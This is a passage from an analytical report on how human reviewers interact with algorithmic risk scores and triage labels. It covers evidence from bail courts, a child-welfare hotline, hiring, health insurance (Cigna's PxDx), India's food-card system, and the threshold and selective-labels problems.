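Kentucky offers an even sharper contrast between agreement and influence, because it shows that advice officials usually reject can still change many decisions. Before June 2011, its judges saw risk scores without any advice. From then on they also received recommendations for lenient bail, but only in cases below a cut-off score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Yet judges departed from the tool's recommendations about two-thirds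 of the time, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article from the Kentucky Law Journal.

Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes, because a judge who releases someone and turns out to be wrong can point out that the official tool advised it. The results fit this explanation but might fit others too. The study did establish that the recommendation had an effect separate from that of the information in the score. This is a good reason not to assume that the admissions result applies to systems that tell reviewers what to do.

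Judges in Virginia received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. An earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. As in Dane County, the tool changed who was treated more harshly but hardly changed the totals.

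Judges in Virginia also often departed from the scores to be lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth calls for a shorter sentence. That is a view about what sentencing is for, so it should not be counted as a failure to predict. Other overrides can reflect much less defensible preferences. In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of Albright's work.

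### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to incorrect labels. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. In the highest-risk cases it also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", meaning the worker should order an investigation. Despite its name, a worker could reject this label with a supervisor's approval.

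For some time the software miscalculated part of its input, often recording a zero for families that had a history with public services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls the law required the county to investigate.

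Workers investigated 66% of all cases labeled "mandatory" and 57% of those given that label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported their judgment. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

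"True" here means the score that the software would have given without the fault, which may itself be wrong about the child. The study therefore does not show how well workers catch the errors of a tool that runs as designed. Many of the miscalculations were also small. Still, these were trained staff handling real reports, and they did not just follow the score they were shown.

When the county introduced the tool, the investigation rate for cases in the true "mandatory" group rose from 58% to 71%. Within that group, however, workers investigated about as often when the fault had produced a low score as when the label appeared correctly, so the label on the individual case cannot explain the whole increase. The tool may have prompted workers to look more closely at family records in general, but the study did not test this.

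Later work at the same hotline examined race. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%, as Lee and colleagues report. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced the excess of investigations among low-risk Black children.

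These findings use different baselines, so they need not conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone, while the field experiment compared workers with and without a tool. People and software can each correct some of the other's disparities. *Better Together?* suggests that a low score may lead workers to set aside a stereotype, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.

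### Monitors who miss the worst advice

Laboratory studies are less reassuring. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, with a prediction for each from either a statistical model or another person. Some participants had to accept the prediction, and others could change it. Participants earned more the closer their answers came to the pupil's real result.

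Participants who could change the prediction did so 63% of the time. But their final answers were slightly worse, off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the prediction. They changed 64% of the predictions with smaller errors but 60% of those with the largest errors, and when they did change a badly wrong prediction, they adjusted it by less.

This result is worrying for organisations that rely on people to catch serious mistakes, but part of it may come from the task. The participants had only the profile, as did the model. If a pupil with an unpromising profile did very well, nothing in the profile would have revealed it to either of them, so the largest errors were probably the hardest to see. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had heard the call and could open the family's records, where the correct information was still available.

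The experiment also found a smaller sign of automation bias. Participants were equally likely to change a prediction whether it came from the model or from a person, but they made smaller changes to the model's. The two sources gave nearly identical predictions, and participants knew both sources were equally accurate on average.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the timing of advice matters. Participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. Wrong advice affected their judgments, especially when it came first. This supports having reviewers such as the IPIC caseworkers record their own view before they see the AI's, though the participants were not officials with a real caseload.

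Reviewers can also give good advice too little weight, which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky call under-response to AI.

### What separates the settings?

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can suggest causes but cannot establish them. The table lists some of the differences.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had besides the label | What disagreeing involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, admissions | Experienced admissions officers | Essays, references and background | Nothing, as the score came without a recommendation |
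| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail in Dane County | Judges | A police statement and a hearing | Making a different decision |
| Imai and colleagues, bail in Utah | Judges | A paper file, with no hearing | Making a different decision |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, child welfare | Trained hotline workers | The call and the county's records | A supervisor's approval, in "mandatory" cases |
| Sele and Chugunova, laboratory | Mostly students | The same profile the model used | Changing a number already filled in |

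Expertise is the most obvious explanation. The professionals in the field mostly kept their own judgment, while the students made the advice slightly worse. But none of these studies gave the same task to experts and novices, and the bail judges whose overrides were no better than random were experts too. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that it may have helped that the hotline workers learned to read a family's records without a score, before the tool arrived. Nobody yet knows whether staff who have always worked with the tool would do as well. If not, review that works in the first years after a launch could weaken as experienced staff leave.

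Access to other information is a more convincing explanation for why the hotline workers could catch errors, since a person can correct a label only if something they know or can look up points to the mistake. But that access does not determine how much a label sways people. The Utah judges had only a file and the Dane County judges had a hearing, yet the PSA changed agreement by about the same amount in both places. The two court systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

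The effect of time per case remains largely untested in real workplaces. De-Arteaga and colleagues review laboratory research that links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on software. None of the field studies here randomly gave some reviewers more time than others. The admissions officers were busy and still responded little to the score, but the study did not compare them with officers who had more time.

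The evidence is strongest for default rules, because in Kentucky the recommendation changed while judges continued to see the scores. The evidence is weaker on whether reviewers follow the label more often when disagreeing takes extra work. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to disagree only in cases with the highest-risk label, so the study could not separate the effect of the extra step from that of the label. Workers rejected a third of the "mandatory" labels despite this requirement.

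Feedback may matter as well. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people learn how far to trust themselves and the software by finding out the correct answer after each case. It suggests that poor results from human–AI teams may partly reflect how researchers study them. Sele and Chugunova gave the students in Switzerland no such feedback because they wanted to imitate jobs where the correct answer emerges late or never. Nobody has yet run their experiment with and without feedback to see whether participants learn to spot the worst advice.

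Feedback in triage is also lopsided, because a hotline worker usually learns what an investigation found but may hear nothing more about a report they closed.

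## What happens to people whose cases fall below the threshold?

Even excellent reviewers can't correct the label on a case they never open. How many people this affects depends largely on where the threshold is set and how many cases staff have time to read.

### 10,000 cases

In an invented example, an organisation receives 10,000 cases, of which 500 are urgent. Its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, so it flags 450 of the urgent cases and mistakenly flags 1,425 of the other 9,500.

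| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,425 | 1,875 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,075 | 8,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Staff open all 1,875 flagged cases. If they judge every one correctly, they dismiss the 1,425 false alarms and act on the 450 urgent cases, but they still miss the 50 urgent cases that the system did not flag. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten of the flagged urgent cases, the organisation finds only 405. Retraining reviewers after a missed case may therefore not fix the problem, because the reviewers may never have seen the case.

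About one in 160 of the unflagged cases, which are labeled "routine", is urgent, compared with one in 20 of all cases before sorting. Someone who opened a few dozen of the unflagged files would probably find no urgent ones.

The 50 have no flag, so in a queue they wait, possibly for much longer than they would have without triage, and in a hiring round they are rejected. Not every miss leads to harm. A review of AI triage in primary care, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and none of its studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. The study with the lowest rate may have used a stricter, harm-based definition of undertriage, which would partly explain the range.

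Someone has to review the unflagged cases to find the ones that were missed. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, considered such a review for DERM, software that analyses photographs of suspicious skin lesions and can discharge people from the urgent cancer pathway without a professional checking. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, a professional's review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so among 10,000 lesions this increase would reduce missed cancers from about 30 to about 12.

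At two hospital trusts, however, reviewers taking this second look overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Most of those lesions must have been harmless, given how few cancers the software misses, so overturning the discharges used up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold is the other way to catch some of the 50, at the price of more false alarms. How far to lower it depends on how bad each error is. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a missed case C_FN, after the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative", and take a case with probability *p* of being urgent. Leaving it unflagged costs *p* × C_FN on average, because the harm arises only if the case is urgent. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

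*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Data can help estimate *p*, but the 19 comes from somebody's judgement of how an hour of wasted staff time compares with, say, a day's delay in treating a sick child. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even a default that nobody in the organisation discussed.

Suppose the software in the example flags cases at 5%, but staff have time for only 1,000. They open the 1,000 with the highest scores, which raises the threshold to, say, 20%. By the formula, 20% is the right threshold if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. The organisation is now acting as though that were true, even if its policy still puts the figure at 19.

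The 875 cases that now fall below the threshold each have between a 5% and 20% probability of being urgent. If the average is 8%, 70 of them are urgent, and the number of missed cases rises from 50 to 120. Counting each false alarm as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 19, total harm rises from 2,375 units to 2,900. If each miss counted as only 4 units, the same change would reduce total harm from 1,625 units to 1,100.

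A manager with 1,000 places does best to fill them from the top of the list however bad a miss is, so a staff shortage doesn't show how bad the manager thinks a miss is. The implied figure of 4 reflects the judgement of whoever sets the budget. Reading the other 875 files would find one urgent case for every 12 or 13 files, and the organisation has decided, perhaps without noticing, that this is not worth paying for.

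The formula also holds only if the scores are accurate probabilities. If the software reports half the true probability for some group of people, such as patients who describe their symptoms in a second language, a 5% threshold works like a 10% threshold for them. The organisation then treats a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm for that group, and 19 times as bad for everyone else.

Commercial tools balance missed cases against false alarms very differently, and a hospital that buys one accepts someone else's judgment of how much a missed case matters. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* compares a tool with 99.6% sensitivity and 67.4% specificity to another with 47.0% and 92.0%, and calls such differences "fundamental design choices". In the caseload above, the first tool would miss 2 cases and raise about 3,100 false alarms, while the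 second would miss 265 cases and raise 760 false alarms.

Buyers often can't see how a triage tool performs at the threshold they will use. Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies of triage technology in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026) and found that reporting of performance at particular thresholds was incomplete. Studies tend to summarize how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds, and a hospital can't work out from that summary how many patients it will miss at its own threshold. Ashour and El-Banna also modelled AI-assisted triage under assumed thresholds and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there are three or four extra false alarms for each avoided miss. Anyone who considers a miss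 as bad as 19 false alarms would easily accept that, but these figures are projections and no hospital has observed them.

A threshold copied from another hospital can miss a larger share of cases than it did there. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four American health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, even though each had tuned the software on its own past patients. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

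Some cases would also be missed at any reasonable threshold. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* studied a process in which ophthalmologists don't look at eye images that the AI has classified as clear. Lowering the threshold recovered part of the lost sensitivity for diabetic eye disease and required only a little extra reading. For age-related macular degeneration, it recovered little sensitivity, even though it required substantially more reading. Several of the missed images had atypical or overlapping features, and software can give such images very low scores.

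### When the number of places is fixed

Some organisations set a threshold and let the workload vary. Others fix the workload, and then the threshold varies.

Suppose the 10,000 cases arrive over 100 days, 100 a day, and staff read the ten with the highest scores each day. On average, ten cases a day score above 20%, but if cases arrive independently of one another, more than ten will do so on about 42% of days and fewer than ten on about 45%. If a woman whose case scores 22% applies on a Tuesday when fewer than ten people score higher, staff read her case. If she applies on Wednesday and 14 people score higher, they don't, even though her circumstances, her score and the software are the same.

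This makes her label hard to explain to her. Nobody looked at her case partly because of 14 other people's cases, and the organisation probably can't show her those files. The label is also hard to test, since a check of whether the software scored her correctly would find nothing wrong. Carrying unopened cases over to the next day helps, though a case that keeps ranking 11th or 12th may still wait a long time.

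Hospitals have been setting thresholds by workload for years. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, which used emergency visits from 2009 and 2010, clinicians asked for a sensitivity of 80% and fewer than 15 false alarms a day before the tool went live. The department had only 352 sepsis cases in 15 months, so they were in effect willing to accept up to about 24 false alarms for each patient the software correctly flagged.

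### Green candidates and red ones

In the caseload above, staff never open an unflagged case. Many organisations would say their own staff do open these cases, because a person clicks "reject" on every file. If the 10,000 cases were job applications, spending five minutes on each of the 8,125 unflagged ones would take about 677 hours, while spending five seconds on each would take about 11.

*Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026 by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them said their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. The regulator concluded that many were probably letting the software decide alone, at least for some candidates. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of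 candidates with scores near the bottom.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a person made the final click.

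In a single hiring round, a recruiter may review successful candidates carefully but approve the system's rejections with little scrutiny. An employer that studied only the people it hired would then find human judgment in every file. The ICO says that human involvement must cover every candidate for the process to count as a human one. In its example of a process that would qualify, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

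The employers took part voluntarily and the regulator did not audit them, so the report can't show how common the practice is across the economy. Employers with something to hide may well have declined to take part. The report also doesn't estimate how many good candidates employers missed because of the red label. It does suggest that people in shortlisting meetings often don't look beyond the top of the list, even when they have every name in front of them. The diagrams by Brännström and colleagues had left that question open.

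Some employers reject applicants without any human involvement. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO has written to 16 organisations that were probably using automated decisions, and they have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

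### Missed cases in Houston and Telangana

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The sepsis software, from the hospital records company Epic, alerted staff when a patient's score reached Epic's recommended threshold. Patients had sepsis in 5,433 of the visits, and the software raised no alert in 3,180 of these (59%). In half of the sepsis visits where it did raise an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

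Those 3,180 patients still saw a clinician, as everyone in an emergency department does, and were treated. Without an alert, they missed at most an earlier warning. That is a much milder consequence than the 50 people in the invented caseload face, because the alert added to the normal process and didn't decide who entered it.

The software's 59% miss rate covers only cases that clinicians caught, because the study's definition of sepsis required that they had ordered both blood cultures and antibiotics. If both the software and the clinicians failed to recognise a patient's sepsis, the patient was counted as not having it, so nobody knows how many cases both missed. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study of the newer version. That version did better than the old one at all four sites, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

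The Indian state of Telangana uses software called Samagra Vedika to check who may have a food security card, which lets poor families buy subsidised grain. The software searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family is ineligible, such as owning a car. Families it labelled ineligible did not routinely meet an official, though officials could override the result if they gave reasons and evidence.

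Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that the software confused Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The authorities rejected her application in 2021. She said no official visited her home, where a visitor could have seen that 13 people lived in three rooms.

The state had cancelled about 1.9 million cards, and the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered it to check all of them in the field. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a check and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471 (7.5%). The government had earlier said that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

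The Pulitzer Center article presents the 7.5% as a minimum for wrongful rejections, which is true of the applications that the state processed but can't be extended to all 1.9 million cards. Families who applied may have been more likely to be eligible than those who didn't, or eligible families may have given up, moved away or never heard about the check. Some cancellations also date from before the software was introduced in 2016. A senior state official told the reporters that departments had tested Samagra Vedika and found "very high levels of accuracy", and that the old system of visits had led to corruption. Still, more than 15,000 families were approved only because a court made officials review cases they had closed.

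### Why the errors stay hidden

The organisation with 10,000 cases has recorded outcomes only for the 1,875 that staff examined, and 450 of those were urgent. If it counts every unexamined case as routine, it will calculate a sensitivity of 450 out of 450, or 100%. If five of the 50 missed people then complain or come back in a worse state, the calculated figure drops to 450 out of 455, or 99%, while the true figure is still 90%.

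Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" here is the recorded outcome of a case, not the triage label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem as arising when "historical decision making blinds us to the true outcome for certain instances". It complicated the bail studies, and it also affects employers, who never learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and content moderation.

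DERM, the skin cancer software, has the same gap. The company had data on 85,955 lesions from hospitals already using it, but only 27,747 had been assessed in hospital with a recent version and had final outcomes usable for calculating sensitivity. The reported 97% sensitivity for cancer is therefore based on about a third of the lesions.

Retraining can make the problem worse. If the organisation retrains its software on only the 1,875 examined cases, the new version learns nothing about the kinds of urgent case that the old one missed. If it adds the other 8,125 to the training data as "not urgent", it mislabels those 50 urgent cases. Either way, the new version is likely to miss similar people, and testing won't reveal this if the test data have the same gap.

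Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the damage from retraining can be as large as the model allows. Their proof can be retold as an example about loans. A lender's applicants are 90% type A and 10% type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. Raising it increases type B's scores and lowers type A's by the same amount. With full information, the best setting is zero, which approves everyone.

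But if the lender starts with a setting slightly above zero, it approves only type B applicants, and all of them repay. Retraining on those loans raises the setting to its maximum, because that best fits the observed repayments. The model now gives type A applicants the lowest scores it can produce, although none of them has ever failed to repay a loan.

This worst case uses a model too simple to score both types highly at once. A realistic model has many adjustable numbers and may go wrong much less. The lesson for triage is that more data of the same kind would not have helped the lender, because a million more loans to type B would have given it no information about type A.

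Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a remedy. For each case without an outcome, the developer sets a range that must contain the true probability, then trains the model to do as well as possible under roughly the worst assumption in that range. The maximum error this can introduce in one round of retraining depends on how many cases lack an outcome and how wide their ranges are. In a simulated lending system, the method produced results close to those of training with every outcome known. However, an organisation that knows nothing about its unflagged cases has to use a range from 0 to 1, so it still needs some way to learn about them.

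*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that one approach relies on differences between human decision-makers. If one official opens more cases than another, the extra cases give some idea of what the stricter official missed. This helps less with software that applies one threshold to everybody, because there is no lenient version to compare it with. The same paper deals with neurological patients, for whom decisions about treatment can prevent anyone from observing whether they would have recovered, and uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. Those judgments are imperfect, but they cover the patients whom ordinary testing leaves out.

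Data collected for another purpose can also fill the gap. In Kenya, software estimates household income to set health insurance premiums. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, rebuilt the model from a national survey of 17,000 households that had measured every household's consumption, regardless of how the model would later score it. The rebuilt model placed 39% of the poorest two-fifths of households above that group. The real system may include steps that the reconstruction lacks. The Kenyan authority maintains that its tool is equitable and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). Payment records alone could not have produced this kind of error rate, because they don't show what a household could afford.

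### What a random audit can find

An organisation without such a survey can take a random sample of its unflagged cases and examine them fully. A sample of 300 from the 8,125 unflagged cases would contain 1.8 missed urgent cases on average. The chance of finding none is about (1 − 50/8,125)^300, or 16%, so after roughly one audit in six a manager might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the software misses nobody.

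Finding no missed cases in a sample still limits how high the miss rate is likely to be. If the true miss rate among unflagged cases were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no misses only about 5% of the time. An organisation that finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In this caseload, that would allow up to 81 missed cases and a sensitivity as low as 85%. As a rule of thumb, zero misses in a sample of *n* is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*.

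The organisation would need to examine about 485 unflagged files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. Estimating the number of missed cases accurately would take far more. Even after opening 2,000 unflagged files, more than the total number flagged, it could estimate only that there were about 50 missed cases, give or take 24. An audit of a few hundred files can show that software is much worse than people think, but it can't reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 93%.

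Miss rates are harder to estimate for small groups. The company behind DERM reported that the software had missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin. The NICE committee noted that the data included few such patients and recommended that a professional keep reviewing their cases until there was more evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, a group with 30 cancers and no misses could still have a miss rate of 10%.

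In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) studied a public chatbot run by a German patient foundation. A separate AI model sorted all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days and rated 1,803 of them "good". People reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged or that users had complained about, and confirmed five critical failures. Two neurologists then read a random 100 of the "good" conversations, 50 each, and found four more critical failures. In one, the chatbot recommended an inappropriate drug for Parkinson's dementia, and in another it confused two medicines.

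Four in 100 is an uncertain estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,803 "good" conversations, that implies between 29 and 177 critical errors, with a central estimate of 72. Review of flagged conversations had confirmed five. Even at the low end of the range, most of the critical errors would be in conversations that the model had rated "good". All four errors in the sample were wrong medical information, while three of the five flagged failures involved users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. No two reviewers independently rated the same conversation, so the study provides no measure of how often neurologists would agree on what counts as critical.

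An organisation can learn more from the same number of files by sampling some groups more heavily, as long as it adjusts for this when calculating the overall rate. Strydom, a consultant in New Zealand, argues in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (2026) that audits should sample more heavily from rejections, because a wrongly accepted case still reaches someone who can catch the mistake. Among rejections, misses are most likely just below the threshold, but part of the sample should also come from the very bottom of the list, given the atypical eye images in the retinal study.

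The people in the sample may also need help quickly. The automated sorting of the chatbot's conversations ran only after the 129 days were over. In one flagged conversation, a user had expressed suicidal thoughts soon after a Parkinson's diagnosis and had received no crisis contacts. The operators fixed the emergency response but could not reach that user because the service was anonymous.

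## When is a later human review adequate?

The review of the Parkinson's chatbot may have protected later users, but it came too late for the user who had written about suicide. A later review is adequate for the person classified if it is likely to correct a wrong label before the label causes irreversible harm, and that likelihood needs to be higher when the harm would be more serious.

For a later human review to be adequate, someone has to open a wrongly labelled case before the harm occurs. The reviewer needs evidence other than the label, because someone who sees only the word "routine" has nothing to check it against. They also need enough time and skill to use that evidence, and the freedom to change what happens next. They need to judge the case independently of whoever or whatever made the first judgement.

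A review corrects a wrong label only if all six conditions hold. If each condition holds for 90% of the wrong labels that met the earlier conditions, the review corrects 0.9^6, or about 53%, of all wrong labels. If one condition never holds, the review corrects nothing, however well the organisation meets the other five.

### Reaching the case in time

Cases most often go unreviewed because they fall below a threshold, but a reviewer can also miss part of a case. The user whose account OpenAI banned eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote to the Canadian government that the company discovered this account only after the police released the user's name. The letter does not describe what the user wrote there, so we can't tell whether knowing about the second account would have changed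 anyone's mind about the first.

How soon a review must happen depends on whether the harm is reversible. An insurer can reimburse a patient for a wrongly refused bill months later, although the patient loses the use of the money in the meantime. A later review cannot undo a two-hour delay in treating sepsis. A late review can therefore be adequate for decisions about money, provided that the patient does not have to fight for it.

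### 35 seconds a case

Before it buys any software, an organisation can check whether reviewers will have enough time. Suppose the 1,875 flagged cases from the earlier example all arrive in one day, and three reviewers have six hours each. Together they have 18 hours, or about 35 seconds per case, to open the file, read it, reach a view and record it.

If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the three reviewers can complete 90 a day. The other 1,785 cases either go ahead on the label alone or wait. If they wait, the backlog passes 8,900 by the end of a five-day week. Reviewing every case would take 375 hours a day and require 63 reviewers.

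In general, *R* reviewers with *H* minutes each can give *t* minutes to each of *N* cases only if

*N* × *t* ≤ *R* × *H*

An organisation that can't hire 60 more people can reduce *N* by raising the threshold until the software flags only 90 cases. But 500 of the 10,000 cases in the example are urgent, so the software would leave at least 410 urgent cases unflagged. The organisation can also reduce *t* by having reviewers give every flagged case a 20-second look, which takes 625 minutes and leaves time for 37 full reviews. That may well be the best use of three people, but the 20-second look is a second round of triage, and the organisation should not claim that people reviewed all 1,875 cases.

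The 12 minutes is an assumption, and some cases need only two. An organisation can find its own figure by timing reviewers on old cases with known answers to see how quickly they can work before they start to miss things. This would also show whether reviewers can interpret what is in the file, since extra time doesn't help those who can't.

### PxDx: signing denials in batches

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check claims for tests and treatments that patients have already had. The system compares each claim with a list of procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If the claim matches the list, the system can approve it automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an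 insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna documents in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a company system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average and 24,200 hours at 12 minutes per claim. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

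When a doctor signs a batch of claims, the 1.2-second average spreads the time over every claim in it, so the doctor may have looked at some claims for longer and at others not at all.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because patients have already had the treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

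Even on Cigna's account, the doctors looked mainly at information the software had already compared. A doctor who checks the same two codes against the same policy will usually find the same mismatch. Cigna adds in the filing that its doctors can and would reverse a denial on appeal if someone gave them information showing that the test was necessary. This suggests that the first review sometimes leaves out existing evidence that would change the outcome.

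ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain. In autumn 2021, a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, as his own doctor had suspected. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, a doctor who did not work for Cigna read his records and found that the test had been justified.

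The second Cigna doctor had evidence beyond the codes and could have reversed the denial, so a lack of independence is a plausible explanation. One case can't prove this, because doctors may disagree for many reasons and journalists choose striking examples. But an organisation that sends appeals to a colleague of the first reviewer, who works under the same policies, should expect few fresh views.

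The old review process had also protected patients, apparently unintentionally, by making small claims cheaper to pay than to deny. A nurse screened each claim and a doctor reviewed it, so a denial could cost the insurer a few hundred dollars. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

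Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that the system let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. Some of the nerve tests may well have been unnecessary. Still, cheaper review affected both how many people Cigna turned down and how carefully it considered each one.

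Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their insurance plans that covered the tests. Three of the six patients had to leave the case. The judge allowed others to proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms.

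The patients say the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge rejected this argument, reasoning that a company cannot read such a term as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage of a case, courts assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

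In August 2026, the two sides agreed to drop one more patient from the case, which left two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, they proposed that written arguments over whether those two can sue on behalf of everyone affected run until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

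### A summary in front of the interview

Cigna's doctors had little information beyond the codes. UK asylum caseworkers have the full transcript of the claimant's interview and, since April 2026, an AI summary from the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool. The tool does not rank or route claims, so its output is not a triage label. But the summary can affect outcomes in a similar way, because a caseworker who relies on it may never notice a fact it leaves out.

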